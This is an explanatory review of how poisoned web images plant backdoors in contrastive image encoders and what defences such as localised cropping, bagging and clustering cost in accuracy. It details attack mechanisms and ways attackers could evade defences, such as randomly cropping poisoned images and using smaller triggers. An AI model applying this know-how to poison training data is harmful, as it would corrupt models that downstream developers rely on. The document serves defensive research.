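# Defences against backdoors in contrastive learning and what they cost the encoder

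## How poisoned images plant a backdoor in a contrastive encoder, and how defences are measured

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled images. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training adjusts the encoder so that two altered versions of the same photograph get similar vectors and different photographs get dissimilar ones. Other developers then need only a small number of labelled examples to build classifiers on those vectors, such as one for traffic signs and another for dog breeds.

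Contrastive learning needs no labels, so the training images can come straight from the web, where anyone can publish images and try to get them into the training set. A few hundred doctored images among more than a hundred thousand can be enough to plant a backdoor. Images that carry a certain mark, the trigger, then tend to be classified as the target class, which the attacker chooses. Images without the trigger are classified much as they would have been without the attack, so the encoder's owner has little reason to suspect anything.

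Some defences change how images are altered during training, some search the training collection for poisoned images, some clean up a finished encoder using images known to be safe, and some only test the encoder for a backdoor. Nearly all of them reduce accuracy, require clean data, add computation or produce false alarms. How large these drawbacks look depends partly on what is measured, which differs between papers.

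### Two views of one image

Training begins by making two randomly altered copies of each image, called views. For MoCo v2, the training method used in many backdoor experiments, *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) lists the usual alterations: cropping and resizing, mirroring, shifting the colours, sometimes turning the picture grey, and blurring it. The encoder should produce similar vectors for two views of the same image, called a positive pair, and dissimilar vectors for views of two different images, called a negative pair.

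A loss function turns this aim into a number that training can reduce. The usual choice is InfoNCE, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a single image, and following the definition in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{e^{c_0/\tau} + e^{c_1/\tau} + \cdots + e^{c_K/\tau}}$$

Let $u$ be the feature vector of one view of an image and $v_0$ the vector of another view of the same image. The vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_K$ come from views of $K$ other images. Each $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v_i$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect $\mathcal{L}$. Training changes the encoder's weights to lower the average of $\mathcal{L}$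 over many images.

The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the probability of correctly choosing, given $u$, which of the $K+1$ candidates comes from the same image. With one negative and a temperature of 0.2, if the right partner has similarity 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the fraction is about 0.98 and the loss about 0.02. If both have the same similarity, the fraction is one half and the loss rises to 0.69. The loss rewards similar vectors for any two views from the same image file, whatever they show, and the attacks depend on this.

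Methods differ in where the other images come from. SimCLR takes them from the same training batch, so it works best with batches of 4,000 to 8,000 images. MoCo (Momentum Contrast) keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches, computed by a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020) presented MoCo v2, which borrows two refinements from SimCLR and runs on a typical machine with eight graphics processors. That is probably one reason it is popular with security researchers, who have to train a new encoder for each attack and each defence. BYOL and SimSiam use only positive pairs, which they draw together.

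Random cropping matters most among the alterations. It cuts out a rectangle of random size and position and stretches it to the size of the full picture. In the common setting that *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes, the rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the picture. One crop of a photograph may show a dog's head and another its tail and some grass. The encoder has to give both similar vectors, so it learns which things belong together. The SimCLR paper, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), compared alterations singly and in pairs, and cropping combined with colour distortion stood out. The conjectured reason was that an encoder trained with cropping alone can match two crops by their shared colours. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, also call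 cropping the most important alteration. Their attack exploits the fact that training treats two crops of one picture as the same thing even when they show entirely different things.

### One encoder, many classifiers

A developer who wants to use a finished encoder collects a small set of labelled images, runs them through it, and trains a downstream classifier on the resulting vectors. For testing an encoder the usual choice is a linear probe, a downstream classifier with a single linear layer on top of an encoder that no longer changes. So simple a classifier can do little sorting of its own, and its accuracy therefore reflects how well the encoder has arranged the images. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained theirs with as little as 1% of the labelled training images. (Self-supervised learning is the wider family of label-free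 methods to which contrastive learning belongs.)

A backdoor in the encoder passes to the classifiers built on it, because they receive only the encoder's vectors, and the vector of an image with the trigger already lies among those of the target class. Zhang and colleagues tested one poisoned encoder on three classification tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All three tasks included the target class, hunting dog, and in each about 90% of the test images with the trigger were classified as hunting dogs. The attacker did not need to know the tasks in advance, but each task did have to contain the target class. When a task does not contain it, the trigger can still lower accuracy. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, trained an encoder on poisoned images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures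 in 100 classes, and then a classifier for the ten classes of the related set CIFAR-10. The classifier got 55.7% of ordinary test images right, but only 20.5% of those with the trigger. Because one backdoor can affect many classifiers, *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on a later defence, treats backdoors in encoders as a severe threat.

Defences against backdoors existed before these attacks, but most were designed for supervised learning, where every training image has a label, and many need the labels to work. Activation Clustering, for example, assumes that poisoned images tend to cluster together. It splits the images of each class into two clusters and treats a lopsided split as a sign of poison. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that without labels there are no classes to split. A few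 supervised defences, mainly those that change the training images, can be adapted to work without labels.

Li and colleagues also found that a defence called SCAN fails against backdoors in contrastive learning. SCAN looks for a mismatch between the vectors of triggered images and those of the target class. In supervised learning these vectors can differ, because the attacker ties the trigger to a label. A contrastive backdoor works by making the vectors similar, so there is no mismatch for SCAN to detect.

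### How the poison gets in

The attacker in this literature is fairly weak. He publishes some images on the web and hopes that a scraper collects them. He does not control training, and he does not know its settings or the encoder's architecture. Saha and colleagues point to SEER, an encoder trained on one billion public Instagram images, as the kind of project at risk, because checking such a collection by hand would cost about as much as labelling it. The attacker wants images with the trigger to fall into the target class and accuracy on all other images to stay unchanged, because a drop might reveal the attack. A stronger attacker could tamper with the encoder's weights directly and then distribute the encoder, as in the BadEncoder attack. Defences that act during pre-training cannot help against this kind of attack.

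In the standard account, poisoned images work because contrastive training treats two random crops of the same image as a positive pair. A poisoned image contains an object of the target class, called the reference object, and the trigger, placed some distance away. Occasionally one crop shows only the object, or part of it, and the other shows only the trigger. Lowering the loss then means giving the two crops similar vectors. After enough such pairs, the encoder places any image containing the trigger near the target class. How often the crops separate the object from the trigger depends on the image's layout, and localised cropping, one of the main defences, tries to make this separation less likely.

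*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) used the effect first, but in an attack without a trigger. The attack joined a particular image that the attacker wanted misclassified and an image of the target class into one picture, so that two crops of the picture would often show one image each. Later papers added triggers to the attack so that they could use it as a comparison. A low score for PoisonedEncoder in those papers partly reflects that it was not designed to use triggers.

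CorruptEncoder, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, places a cut-out reference object and a trigger patch separately on an unrelated background. It needs only a few pictures of the target class (three in most of their experiments), while some earlier attacks used several hundred. A variant, CorruptEncoder+, adds images that strengthen the encoder's association between the reference object and the rest of its class.

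SSL-Backdoor, the attack of Saha and colleagues, is older and simpler: the attacker pastes a small coloured patch on photographs of the target class. The attack evidently needs the patch in both views of an image. When Saha and colleagues arranged training so that only one view of each poisoned image could contain the patch, the average number of test images that the trigger caused to be misclassified as the target class fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for an encoder trained on clean data. This is evidence against the explanation that the encoder learns to match the patch in one view with the animal in the other. They hypothesise instead that a rigid patch, which looks nearly the same in every view, gives the encoder an easy feature for matching the two, and that the encoder comes to treat the patch as part of the target class because it appears only on images of that class. Consistent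 with this, the attack hardly worked on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older training methods that do not pull views together.

CTRL, the attack of Li and colleagues, also works with the trigger in both views. The trigger is a faint frequency pattern that covers the whole image, survives cropping and recolouring, and is invisible to the eye. Li and colleagues explain its effect with a short calculation. Let $a$ be the encoder's vector for an image of the target class and $t$ its vector for the trigger, and suppose that the vector of the poisoned image is a mixture of the two, $p = (1-\alpha)a + \alpha t$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With a prime for the second view, and a dot for the product that measures how alike two vectors are, the similarity that training tries to raise is

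$$p \cdot p' = (1-\alpha)^2\, a \cdot a' + \alpha^2\, t \cdot t' + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(a \cdot t' + t \cdot a')$$

The first term compares the image with itself and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term creates the backdoor, because it grows when the trigger and the target class get similar vectors. The mixture assumption holds only approximately for real encoders, but the calculation shows how a backdoor can form even when no crop separates the trigger from the object. SSL-Backdoor may work in a similar way. If so, there is a clear reason to expect a defence that only keeps the two views close together to stop CorruptEncoder, and a much weaker reason to expect it to stop CTRL.

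An attacker can also backdoor an encoder trained on image-text pairs by writing the name of the target class into the caption of a picture that contains the trigger.

### What the numbers measure

Clean accuracy and attack success rate describe an encoder's condition. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the downstream classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that it puts in the target class. Zhang and colleagues call clean accuracy "backdoored accuracy" when the encoder was trained on poisoned data, but a separate name is unnecessary if the training data is stated. Attack success rate needs a baseline because a classifier that guesses among ten classes puts 10% of images in the target class even without a backdoor. With a hundred classes, the figure is 1%.

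The utility loss from a defence is the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same training without it. An encoder that reaches 60.8% undefended and 58.8% defended has lost two points. One can make the comparison on clean or poisoned data. The clean comparison arguably matters more in practice, because the encoder's owner loses this accuracy whether or not anybody attacks.

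Saha and colleagues reported their attack's success as a count of false positives, meaning images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class, and did not give rates. Their main test set held 50 images of each of 100 classes, so 4,950 images could be false positives. Their average of 461 for MoCo v2 is therefore a rate of 9.3%, and their 1,442 for BYOL is 29%. The counts also depend on the size of the test. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and again 50 validation images each, they reported 1,013 false positives for a Rottweiler target, which is a rate of about 2%. The same count in the smaller test would be a rate of 20%.

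Zhang and colleagues objected to the counts for this reason and wrote that SSL-Backdoor stays below 10% when its counts are converted to rates. That is right for MoCo v2 with a probe trained on 1% of the labels, but wrong by a factor of three for BYOL. Results also vary widely around the average. With BYOL, the attack produced 289 false positives (6%) when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 3,682 (74%) when it was a gas mask. Tejankar and colleagues later used the same setting and reported both the count and the rate.

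Some papers also report accuracy on images with the trigger. This figure combines the effect of the backdoor with the effect of the patch covering part of the picture. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, pasting the trigger on the test images lowered a clean BYOL encoder's accuracy from 60.0% to 53.2%.

Defences that search for poisoned images are also measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the defence finds, and precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. At 50% precision, the defender discards one clean image for every poisoned one.

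### The CorruptEncoder test bed

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, and several defences against it, in one fixed setting. They pre-trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with MoCo v2 for 200 epochs on 100 random ImageNet classes. The attacker supplied 650 of the images, a poisoning ratio of 0.5%. The linear probe then classified images from 100 other ImageNet classes, with African hunting dog as the target class. They cite limited computing resources as the reason for using a subset of ImageNet, since they trained more than 220 encoders in total.

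With no attack or defence, clean accuracy was 60.8%, and 0.4% of the images with the trigger were classified as hunting dogs. Under attack, clean accuracy was 61.2% and the attack success rate was 89.9%. CorruptEncoder+ raised the success rate to 97.8%, with clean accuracy at 61.7%. The slight gains in accuracy may be noise, or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the poisoned images may contribute a little to training like any others. Either way, a loss of a few tenths of a point in clean accuracy means very little in this setting.

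They also ran the older attacks in the same setting and varied the probe's task. The first column below uses the pre-training classes again, the second uses the 100 other classes, and the last two use a collection of pet breeds and a collection of flowers. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Same 100 classes | 100 other classes | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
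| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 1 |
| CTRL | 28.8 | 20.5 | 35.4 | 18 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7 | 53.2 | 45.8 | 44.4 |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 89 |

These figures come from the attack's inventors, though they seem to have treated the rival attacks generously, giving SSL-Backdoor and CTRL each 650 pictures of the target class. CorruptEncoder also had success rates above 93% against MoCo v2 when the encoder was pre-trained on quite different data, either MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, or SUN397, a collection of places.

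### How strong the attacks are in later tests

In their January 2026 review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy rate most of the attacks they compare as highly successful, two of them at over 90% and over 95%, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. They ran no tests of their own, and their ratings omit the four attacks in the table above, so the review is better evidence of the field's general opinion than of what any of these attacks does to an encoder.

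*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, SimSiam, BYOL and MoCo v2, using 1% poison and "truck" as the target class. SSL-Backdoor reached between 13% (MoCo v2) and 39% (BYOL). CTRL reached 97.9% with SimCLR, 93.2% with SimSiam and about 66% with BYOL, but stayed at chance level (10%) with MoCo v2. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder never rose above chance. Two newer attacks succeeded with all four methods. BLTO, which tunes its trigger against a simulated victim, exceeded 90%, and Noisy Alignment, which like CorruptEncoder relies on crops that separate the trigger from the target class, exceeded 88%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL almost completely failed, while Noisy Alignment reached around 85%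 with MoCo v2 and close to 100% with the other three methods.

The result for CorruptEncoder is hard to reconcile with 89.9%. Dai and colleagues argue that the attack assumes the target class is absent from the pre-training data, and that the many clean images of that class interfere if it is present. The test with 100 other classes fits this explanation, but the first column of the table does not, because there the attack succeeded in 96.2% of cases even though the pre-training data included the target class. The ratio of clean to poisoned images may matter more than whether the class is present at all. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean trucks against roughly 500 poisoned images, whereas an ImageNet class has about 1,300 images against 650 poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little room for an object and a trigger side by side. Dai and colleagues dropped CorruptEncoder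 before their ImageNet-100 experiments, so they never tested it on the kind of data for which its inventors report success.

Results for CTRL also vary widely. Li and colleagues report a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but their own comparison at a fixed 1% poisoning rate gives 62% to 85%, depending on the training method, and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. With MoCo v2, Zhang and colleagues got 18% to 35% using a stronger version of the pattern, while the attack failed for Dai and colleagues. The training method, the data and the strength of the trigger each change the result by tens of percentage points. A low attack success rate after a defence is therefore informative only when compared with the undefended rate from the same set-up. On MoCo v2, for example, CTRL may already have been failing before the defence was applied.

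The basic set-up has still changed little. *DEFUSE* (August 2026), a defence paper, tests a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisoned images, as earlier work did, but uses SimSiam as the training method. It also tests CLIP, OpenAI's much larger image-text model. Most of what researchers know about how much these defences harm the encoder comes from small encoders and about 130,000 images, far fewer than SEER's billion.

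## Training without random cropping, and the other defences tried first

CorruptEncoder relies on pairs of crops in which one shows the reference object and the other the trigger. The simplest way to prevent such pairs is to train without random cropping. Both views then show the whole picture, perhaps mirrored, recoloured or blurred, so both views of a poisoned image contain the object and the trigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this defence against their own attack in *CorruptEncoder*, again with MoCo v2 and 100 ImageNet classes.

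Without random cropping, the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 2.0%, and that of the stronger CorruptEncoder+ fell from 97.8% to 1.5%. An encoder trained without cropping on clean data also sent 2.2% of the images with the trigger to the target class, so the remaining 2% are probably ordinary mistakes by a weak classifier, not effects of the backdoor. But removing cropping also made the encoder much less useful. With clean training data, clean accuracy fell from 60.8% to 32.4%.

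Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing random cropping with ContrastiveCrop, a method from other researchers that estimates where the main object is and crops there. This is meant to produce fewer views that show only background. With clean training data, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 61.3%. ContrastiveCrop did nothing against the attack, which succeeded in 90.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that the region it selects in a poisoned image includes both the object and the trigger, so crops from that region can still separate them.

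A low attack success rate can also mean that the encoder is bad. The trigger makes an image resemble the target class, which helps the attacker only if the downstream classifier recognises that class. When Liu and colleagues tested PoisonedEncoder, the attack succeeded in every trial for most target classes, but in only 11% of trials for "dog" and 56% for "monkey". The classifier classified those two classes least accurately, at 49.5% and 54.2%. The encoder trained without cropping was also weak, so part of the drop to 2.0% may come from its poor features rather than the missing pairs of crops.

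This result may not carry over to every attack, because Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only against the two versions of CorruptEncoder. CTRL, for example, uses a trigger that covers the whole picture, so it appears in both views even with cropping. Training without cropping therefore doesn't disrupt how CTRL works.

### Why the encoder needs cropping

In contrastive training, an encoder can use any cue that helps it match two views of the same picture, and it often learns the easiest one. When both views show the whole picture, the arrangement of light and dark areas is usually enough to tell it apart from thousands of others. An encoder that relies on this arrangement can bring the loss close to zero without learning to give similar vectors to a dog on a lawn and the same dog on a sofa. Once the loss is that low, it provides little signal to change the encoder further.

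*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the SimCLR paper of 2020, shows that an encoder can learn to identify positive pairs almost perfectly without learning good features. No single alteration of the images was enough to produce good features, but combining two made the matching harder and the features far better. To compare alterations one at a time, the researchers first cropped each ImageNet picture once, because the pictures differ in size, and then altered only one of two copies of that crop. This is not quite training without cropping, but with only colour distortion, for example, both views show the same region with the same layout.

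Cropping makes the matching usefully harder. The encoder has to relate a part to the whole, such as an ear to a dog, when one crop lies inside the other, and to relate neighbouring parts when the crops lie side by side. Earlier methods created such tasks with special network architectures or fixed ways of dividing up the image, whereas random cropping creates both without changing the network.

Cropping preserves colour, which gives the encoder an easy cue. The SimCLR researchers found that a count of the colour values in a crop is enough to identify the picture it came from. In their tests on the full ImageNet, raising the colour distortion from one eighth of its normal strength to full normal strength increased accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur increased it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.4%. Such a network can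 learn from the labels that two differently coloured cars belong together, but a contrastive encoder learns what to ignore only from the alterations. A defence that weakens them is therefore likely to reduce its accuracy more than that of a supervised network.

### Changing the size of the crops

A milder option is to keep random cropping but change the range of crop sizes, which is usually 8% to 100% of the picture. Larger crops should make the attack harder, because they are less likely to show the object alone.

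The geometry that Zhang and colleagues use to design their poisoned images makes this precise. Take a picture twice as wide as it is high, close to the proportions they found best for the attacker when the object is square. The reference object fills the left half, a square with sides of length $w$, and the trigger is somewhere in the right half. A square crop with sides of length $s$, smaller than $w$, can start anywhere from the left edge up to a distance of $2w - s$. It lies entirely within the object if it starts no further than $w - s$ from the left edge. With a random position, the probability that the crop shows only the object is therefore

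$$p = \frac{w - s}{2w - s}$$

For very small crops, $p$ is close to one half. It falls to one third for a crop that covers an eighth of the picture ($s = w/2$), to one sixth for one that covers about a third ($s = 0.8w$), and to zero for one that covers half. A pair helps the attacker only if the other view also contains the whole trigger and no part of the object, so the probability of such a pair is even lower.

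Allowing only crops larger than half of the picture would rule out such pairs in this layout. However, two crops of that size always overlap, and the more they overlap, the easier they are to match without recognising any object. Zhang and colleagues tried random cropping at several scales other than the default, and the attack success rate fell only where accuracy also dropped sharply. Changing the size of both crops weakens the useful pairs along with the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues instead propose localised cropping, which keeps the size range of the first crop and restricts where the second can lie.

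### Five defences against PoisonedEncoder

Liu and colleagues had already tested training without random cropping and four other defences against PoisonedEncoder in 2022. They concluded that each defence lowers the encoder's utility or requires a large clean dataset. Their results support this for four of the five, but the other, a search for poisoned images, fails for a different reason.

The experiments used ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained with SimCLR for 300 epochs on either the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or the 100,000 of Tiny-ImageNet, with 1% of poisoned images added. The downstream classifier was tested on STL10, which has ten classes. The attacker tried to make it assign one particular test image to a wrong class of the attacker's choice. Each attack success rate is an average over ten trials with one such image each, so it can change only in steps of ten percentage points,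 and a difference of one step means little.

The paper also describes a version of PoisonedEncoder that uses a trigger, which caused 96.5% of the STL10 images containing it to be classified as the target class. Liu and colleagues did not test the five defences against that version, so their results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. But the two versions share a mechanism, since each poisoned image joins two pictures that random crops can separate.

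The paper gives exact figures for two of the defences, which this table shows in per cent. All the encoders in the table were trained on poisoned data.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: success | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 71.5 | 70 | 63.7 |
| No random cropping | 10 | 39.1 | 10 | 38.0 |
| Bagging | 0 | 43.1 | 0 | 41.5 |

Without random cropping, the attack succeeded in one trial out of ten, about what one would expect by chance. A classifier that is wrong about 61% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would pick the attacker's class in roughly 7% of cases. Accuracy fell by 32.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 25.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues later measured a loss of 28.4 points with a different training method and larger images, so a large loss does not seem to depend on one set-up.

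Bagging trains many models on small random samples of the data and outputs the class they predict most often. Liu and colleagues drew 100 samples of 500 images, pre-trained an encoder on each and built a classifier on each encoder. A poisoned image can influence only the encoders whose samples contain it, so if there are few enough poisoned images, the final prediction provably stays the same.

This experiment had far too many poisoned images for such a proof. A sample of 500 images contained about five poisoned ones on average, and fewer than one sample in a hundred would contain none. Each poisoned image ends up in about one of the 100 samples, so even a unanimous vote is safe against only about 50 poisoned images, and the attacker had supplied 500 in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in Tiny-ImageNet. The attack still failed every time, most likely because an encoder trained on 500 images learns little,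 including about the connection that the attacker wants. Voting cannot make up for features that none of the encoders has learned, because it only cancels mistakes that differ between them.

Bagging lowered accuracy by 28.4 points with CIFAR-10 and 22.2 with Tiny-ImageNet, slightly less than training without cropping did. Larger samples would presumably improve the encoders, but each would contain more poisoned images and the provable protection would shrink. The finished system also needs more computation to run, because every new image has to pass through 100 encoders.

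**Early stopping.** A defender can also end training early, hoping that the encoder learns ordinary features before it learns the attacker's connection. Liu and colleagues varied the number of epochs for both pre-training the encoder and training the downstream classifier. Fewer epochs lowered the attack success rate in both cases, but also lowered accuracy.

There is no obvious reason for the poison to take effect later than the rest of the data. Every epoch uses each image once, so the poisoned share of the training pairs stays at 1% throughout training. The encoder learns the attacker's connection the same way it learns that an ear and a tail belong to one dog. The attack also depends on the ordinary features, because the classifier must recognise the target class before it can assign the attacker's picture to it. Early stopping might work better against an attack that the encoder learns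 slowly, but in these experiments the defender had to give up accuracy to weaken the attack.

**Removing duplicates and clustering.** This defence searches the data before training starts. PoisonedEncoder joins a picture the attacker wants misclassified to a picture of the target class, side by side or one above the other, in either order. With one picture to be misclassified and 50 of the target class, these four layouts give only 200 combinations, so a set of 500 poisoned images must contain many exact copies. A defender can easily delete the copies, but an attacker with more pictures of the target class can avoid making them.

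Liu and colleagues therefore also sorted the remaining images into 100 clusters by comparing their pixels directly, then discarded the four clusters whose images were most alike, one for each layout. This stopped the original attack. But the attacker could crop the two pictures at random before joining them, so that the poisoned images no longer resembled one another pixel by pixel. With crops covering 80% of each picture, the defence missed nearly all the poisoned images, and the attack success rate stayed high.

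Liu and colleagues' general conclusion does not fit this case. The search needs no clean data, and they report no loss of accuracy from it, although they did measure how many clean images it wrongly flagged. However, an attacker who expects the search can evade it with a simple change. This change does weaken the attack, which became less successful as the crops got smaller even without any defence. A search that compared feature vectors instead of pixels might be harder to evade, but they did not test one.

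**Fine-tuning on clean images.** The last defence trains the encoder for another 300 epochs after pre-training, at a low learning rate, on images known to be clean. It reduced the attack success rate without reducing accuracy, which none of the three changes to training achieved. Liu and colleagues took the clean images from the original pre-training data, before it was poisoned. A developer who has scraped images from the web has no such set and must have people check a large number of them, which is the manual work that training on unlabelled data was supposed to avoid.

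## Localised cropping: taking both views from nearby regions

Localised cropping still crops at random, but takes the second view of each image from roughly the same place as the first. Zhang and colleagues proposed it as a defence against their own attack, CorruptEncoder. Because the two views are close together, one should rarely show the reference object while the other shows the trigger. The defence needs no clean images or labels and adds almost no computation to training.

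Localised cropping cut CorruptEncoder's attack success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%. An encoder trained with the same defence on clean data also scored 0.9%, so by this measure the defence removed the backdoor completely. The success rate of CorruptEncoder+, the stronger version, fell from 97.8% to 0.8%. With clean training data, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2%. This 4.6-point loss is about a sixth of the loss from training without any cropping, but it still means that the classifier makes about 12% more mistakes.

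### The procedure

Training handles each picture in four steps.

1. Crop a first view of random size from a random place, as usual.
2. Enlarge that region by a fraction δ, which adds a margin around it.
3. Crop the second view at random from inside the enlarged region.
4. Apply the other alterations, such as recolouring and blurring, to both views, and train the encoder to give them similar vectors.

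With a small δ, the second view must overlap the first or lie just beside it. A larger δ lets it lie farther away, and once the region covers the whole image, training uses ordinary random cropping.

Zhang and colleagues write that they "enlarge the cropped region by δ fraction", which could refer to the region's sides or its area. For a square crop with sides of 100 pixels, the δ of 0.2 in their main test gives sides of 120 pixels on the first reading and about 110 on the second. If δ refers to area, a developer who lengthens the sides by 20% enlarges the area by 44%, which is a δ of 0.44, and at 0.5 the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also do not explain how large the second view may be, or what happens when the enlarged region would extend beyond the edge of the picture.

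### Counting the harmful pairs

An example shows why the defence should work. A poisoned picture is 400 pixels wide and 200 high. The reference object fills the left half, and a 40 × 40 pixel trigger sits in the middle of the right half, between 280 and 320 pixels from the left edge. Both views are crops of 100 × 100 pixels.

Under ordinary random cropping, the left edge of a crop can lie anywhere from 0 to 300 pixels. The crop shows only the object if its left edge lies between 0 and 100, which has a probability of one third. To contain the whole trigger, a crop must start between 220 and 280 pixels from the left and between 20 and 80 pixels from the top, out of a possible 100. Such a crop contains nothing of the object. The probabilities are

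$$p_1 = \frac{100}{300} \approx 0.33, \qquad p_2 = \frac{60}{300}\cdot\frac{60}{100} = 0.12$$

The two crops are independent, so there is a 0.04 probability that the first shows only the object and the second shows the trigger. The reverse order is equally useful to the attacker, so the total probability is 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues average this product over all crop sizes $s$ up to the height of the picture, $S$, treating each size as equally likely:

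$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

For this picture, $p$ is about 0.022, or 0.045 counting both orders. If all 650 poisoned pictures had this layout and each appeared once in each of the 200 epochs, about 5,800 of the 26 million training pairs would be harmful. This estimate is rough because real objects and crops vary more, but it suggests that one harmful pair in several thousand is enough for a backdoor that works nine times out of ten.

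Now suppose the defender uses localised cropping with δ = 0.2, applied to the sides. This puts a 10-pixel margin around a 100-pixel crop. If the first view shows only the object, it ends at most 200 pixels from the left, so the enlarged region ends at 210 at most. The trigger begins at 280, so the second view cannot include it. If the first view contains the trigger, it starts at 220 or later and the enlarged region starts at 210 or later, so the second view cannot include the object, and the probability of a harmful pair is zero.

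However, the count is also zero at δ = 0.5. The margin is then 25 pixels, and a region around a view of the object ends at 225. A region around a view of the trigger can include a strip of the object 5 pixels wide, which is too narrow to contain a 100-pixel view. A δ of 0.5 protects the encoder less well than 0.2 does, although by this calculation it should protect it just as well.

### The trade-off between accuracy and protection

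Zhang and colleagues used four values of δ to train encoders on poisoned data. The table gives the results in per cent, with the undefended encoder for comparison.

| δ | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 56.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 58.5 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 61.0 | 84.1 |
| No defence | 61.2 | 89.9 |

A setting of 0.1 gives slightly lower accuracy than 0.2 for the same protection, so there is little reason to choose it. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 recovers 2.2 points of accuracy, but the attack then succeeds about one time in six. At 0.5 the encoder is almost as accurate as an undefended one and almost as vulnerable. None of the four settings comes close to keeping both accuracy and protection. Values between 0.2 and 0.3 might do slightly better than either, but Zhang and colleagues reported no results for them.

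A defender choosing δ can measure accuracy but not the attack success rate, because he does not know the trigger or even whether there is one. If he adjusts δ until accuracy looks good, he will move it towards 0.5 and lose the protection without noticing. He could poison a trial run and measure the result, but he would learn only about the attack he imitated.

### What the simple count leaves out

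The count covers only pairs in which one view lies entirely inside the object and the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. Zhang and colleagues simplify in a similar way when they explain the defence, saying that two nearby views both include the object, both include the trigger, or include neither. Many crops contain part of the object and part of the rest of the picture, so they fall between these cases.

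A 160-pixel square crop that starts 120 pixels from the left shows 80 pixels of the object and 80 pixels of background, and stops just short of the trigger. With δ = 0.5, the margin is 40 pixels, so a second view of the same size can start at 160 and end at 320. That view contains the whole trigger and only 40 pixels of the object. Training still draws the two views together, and the clearest differences between them are that the first shows more of the object and the second shows the trigger.

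Zhang and colleagues did not count such pairs or test their effect, so it is an inference that these pairs make the attack work, but it fits the measurements. If the first view contains none of the trigger, the margin must be at least 40 pixels wide for the second to contain all of it. The largest square crop in this picture has sides of 200 pixels, and its margin is 20 pixels at δ = 0.2, 30 at δ = 0.3 and 50 at δ = 0.5. The second view can therefore contain the whole trigger only at δ = 0.5, where the attack mostly works. At δ = 0.3 it can contain up to three quarters of the trigger, and the attack succeeds occasionally.

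If δ refers to area, the margins are less than half as wide, and the explanation would then have to depend on views that contain only part of the trigger.

Such pairs need large crops even at δ = 0.5, so there cannot be very many of them, yet the attack regains nearly all its strength. It may need only a fraction of its usual harmful pairs to do so, since Zhang and colleagues found that the success rate rises quickly with the poisoning ratio and then levels off.

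Another kind of pair is possible at any δ if the second view can be much smaller than the first. In these pairs, the first view contains both the object and the trigger, and the second contains only one of them. The attack fails at δ = 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that these pairs alone are not enough for it to succeed.

If the defence depends on how wide the margin is relative to the trigger, an attacker could respond with a smaller trigger. At δ = 0.2 the largest crops have a margin of 20 pixels, so a 20-pixel trigger could fit entirely within it. Zhang and colleagues report that, without a defence, their attack works well once the trigger is larger than about 20 pixels. They did not test smaller triggers against localised cropping.

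### Why nearby views teach the encoder less

Accuracy falls because the two views overlap much more than they do with ordinary cropping, as the example shows. With ordinary cropping and 100-pixel crops, 44% of all pairs share no pixels, and the overlap covers 20% of a view on average. With δ = 0.2 and views of equal size, the second view can shift by at most 10 pixels in each direction, so the overlap is at least 81% and averages 90%. Even at δ = 0.5, the average is 77%.

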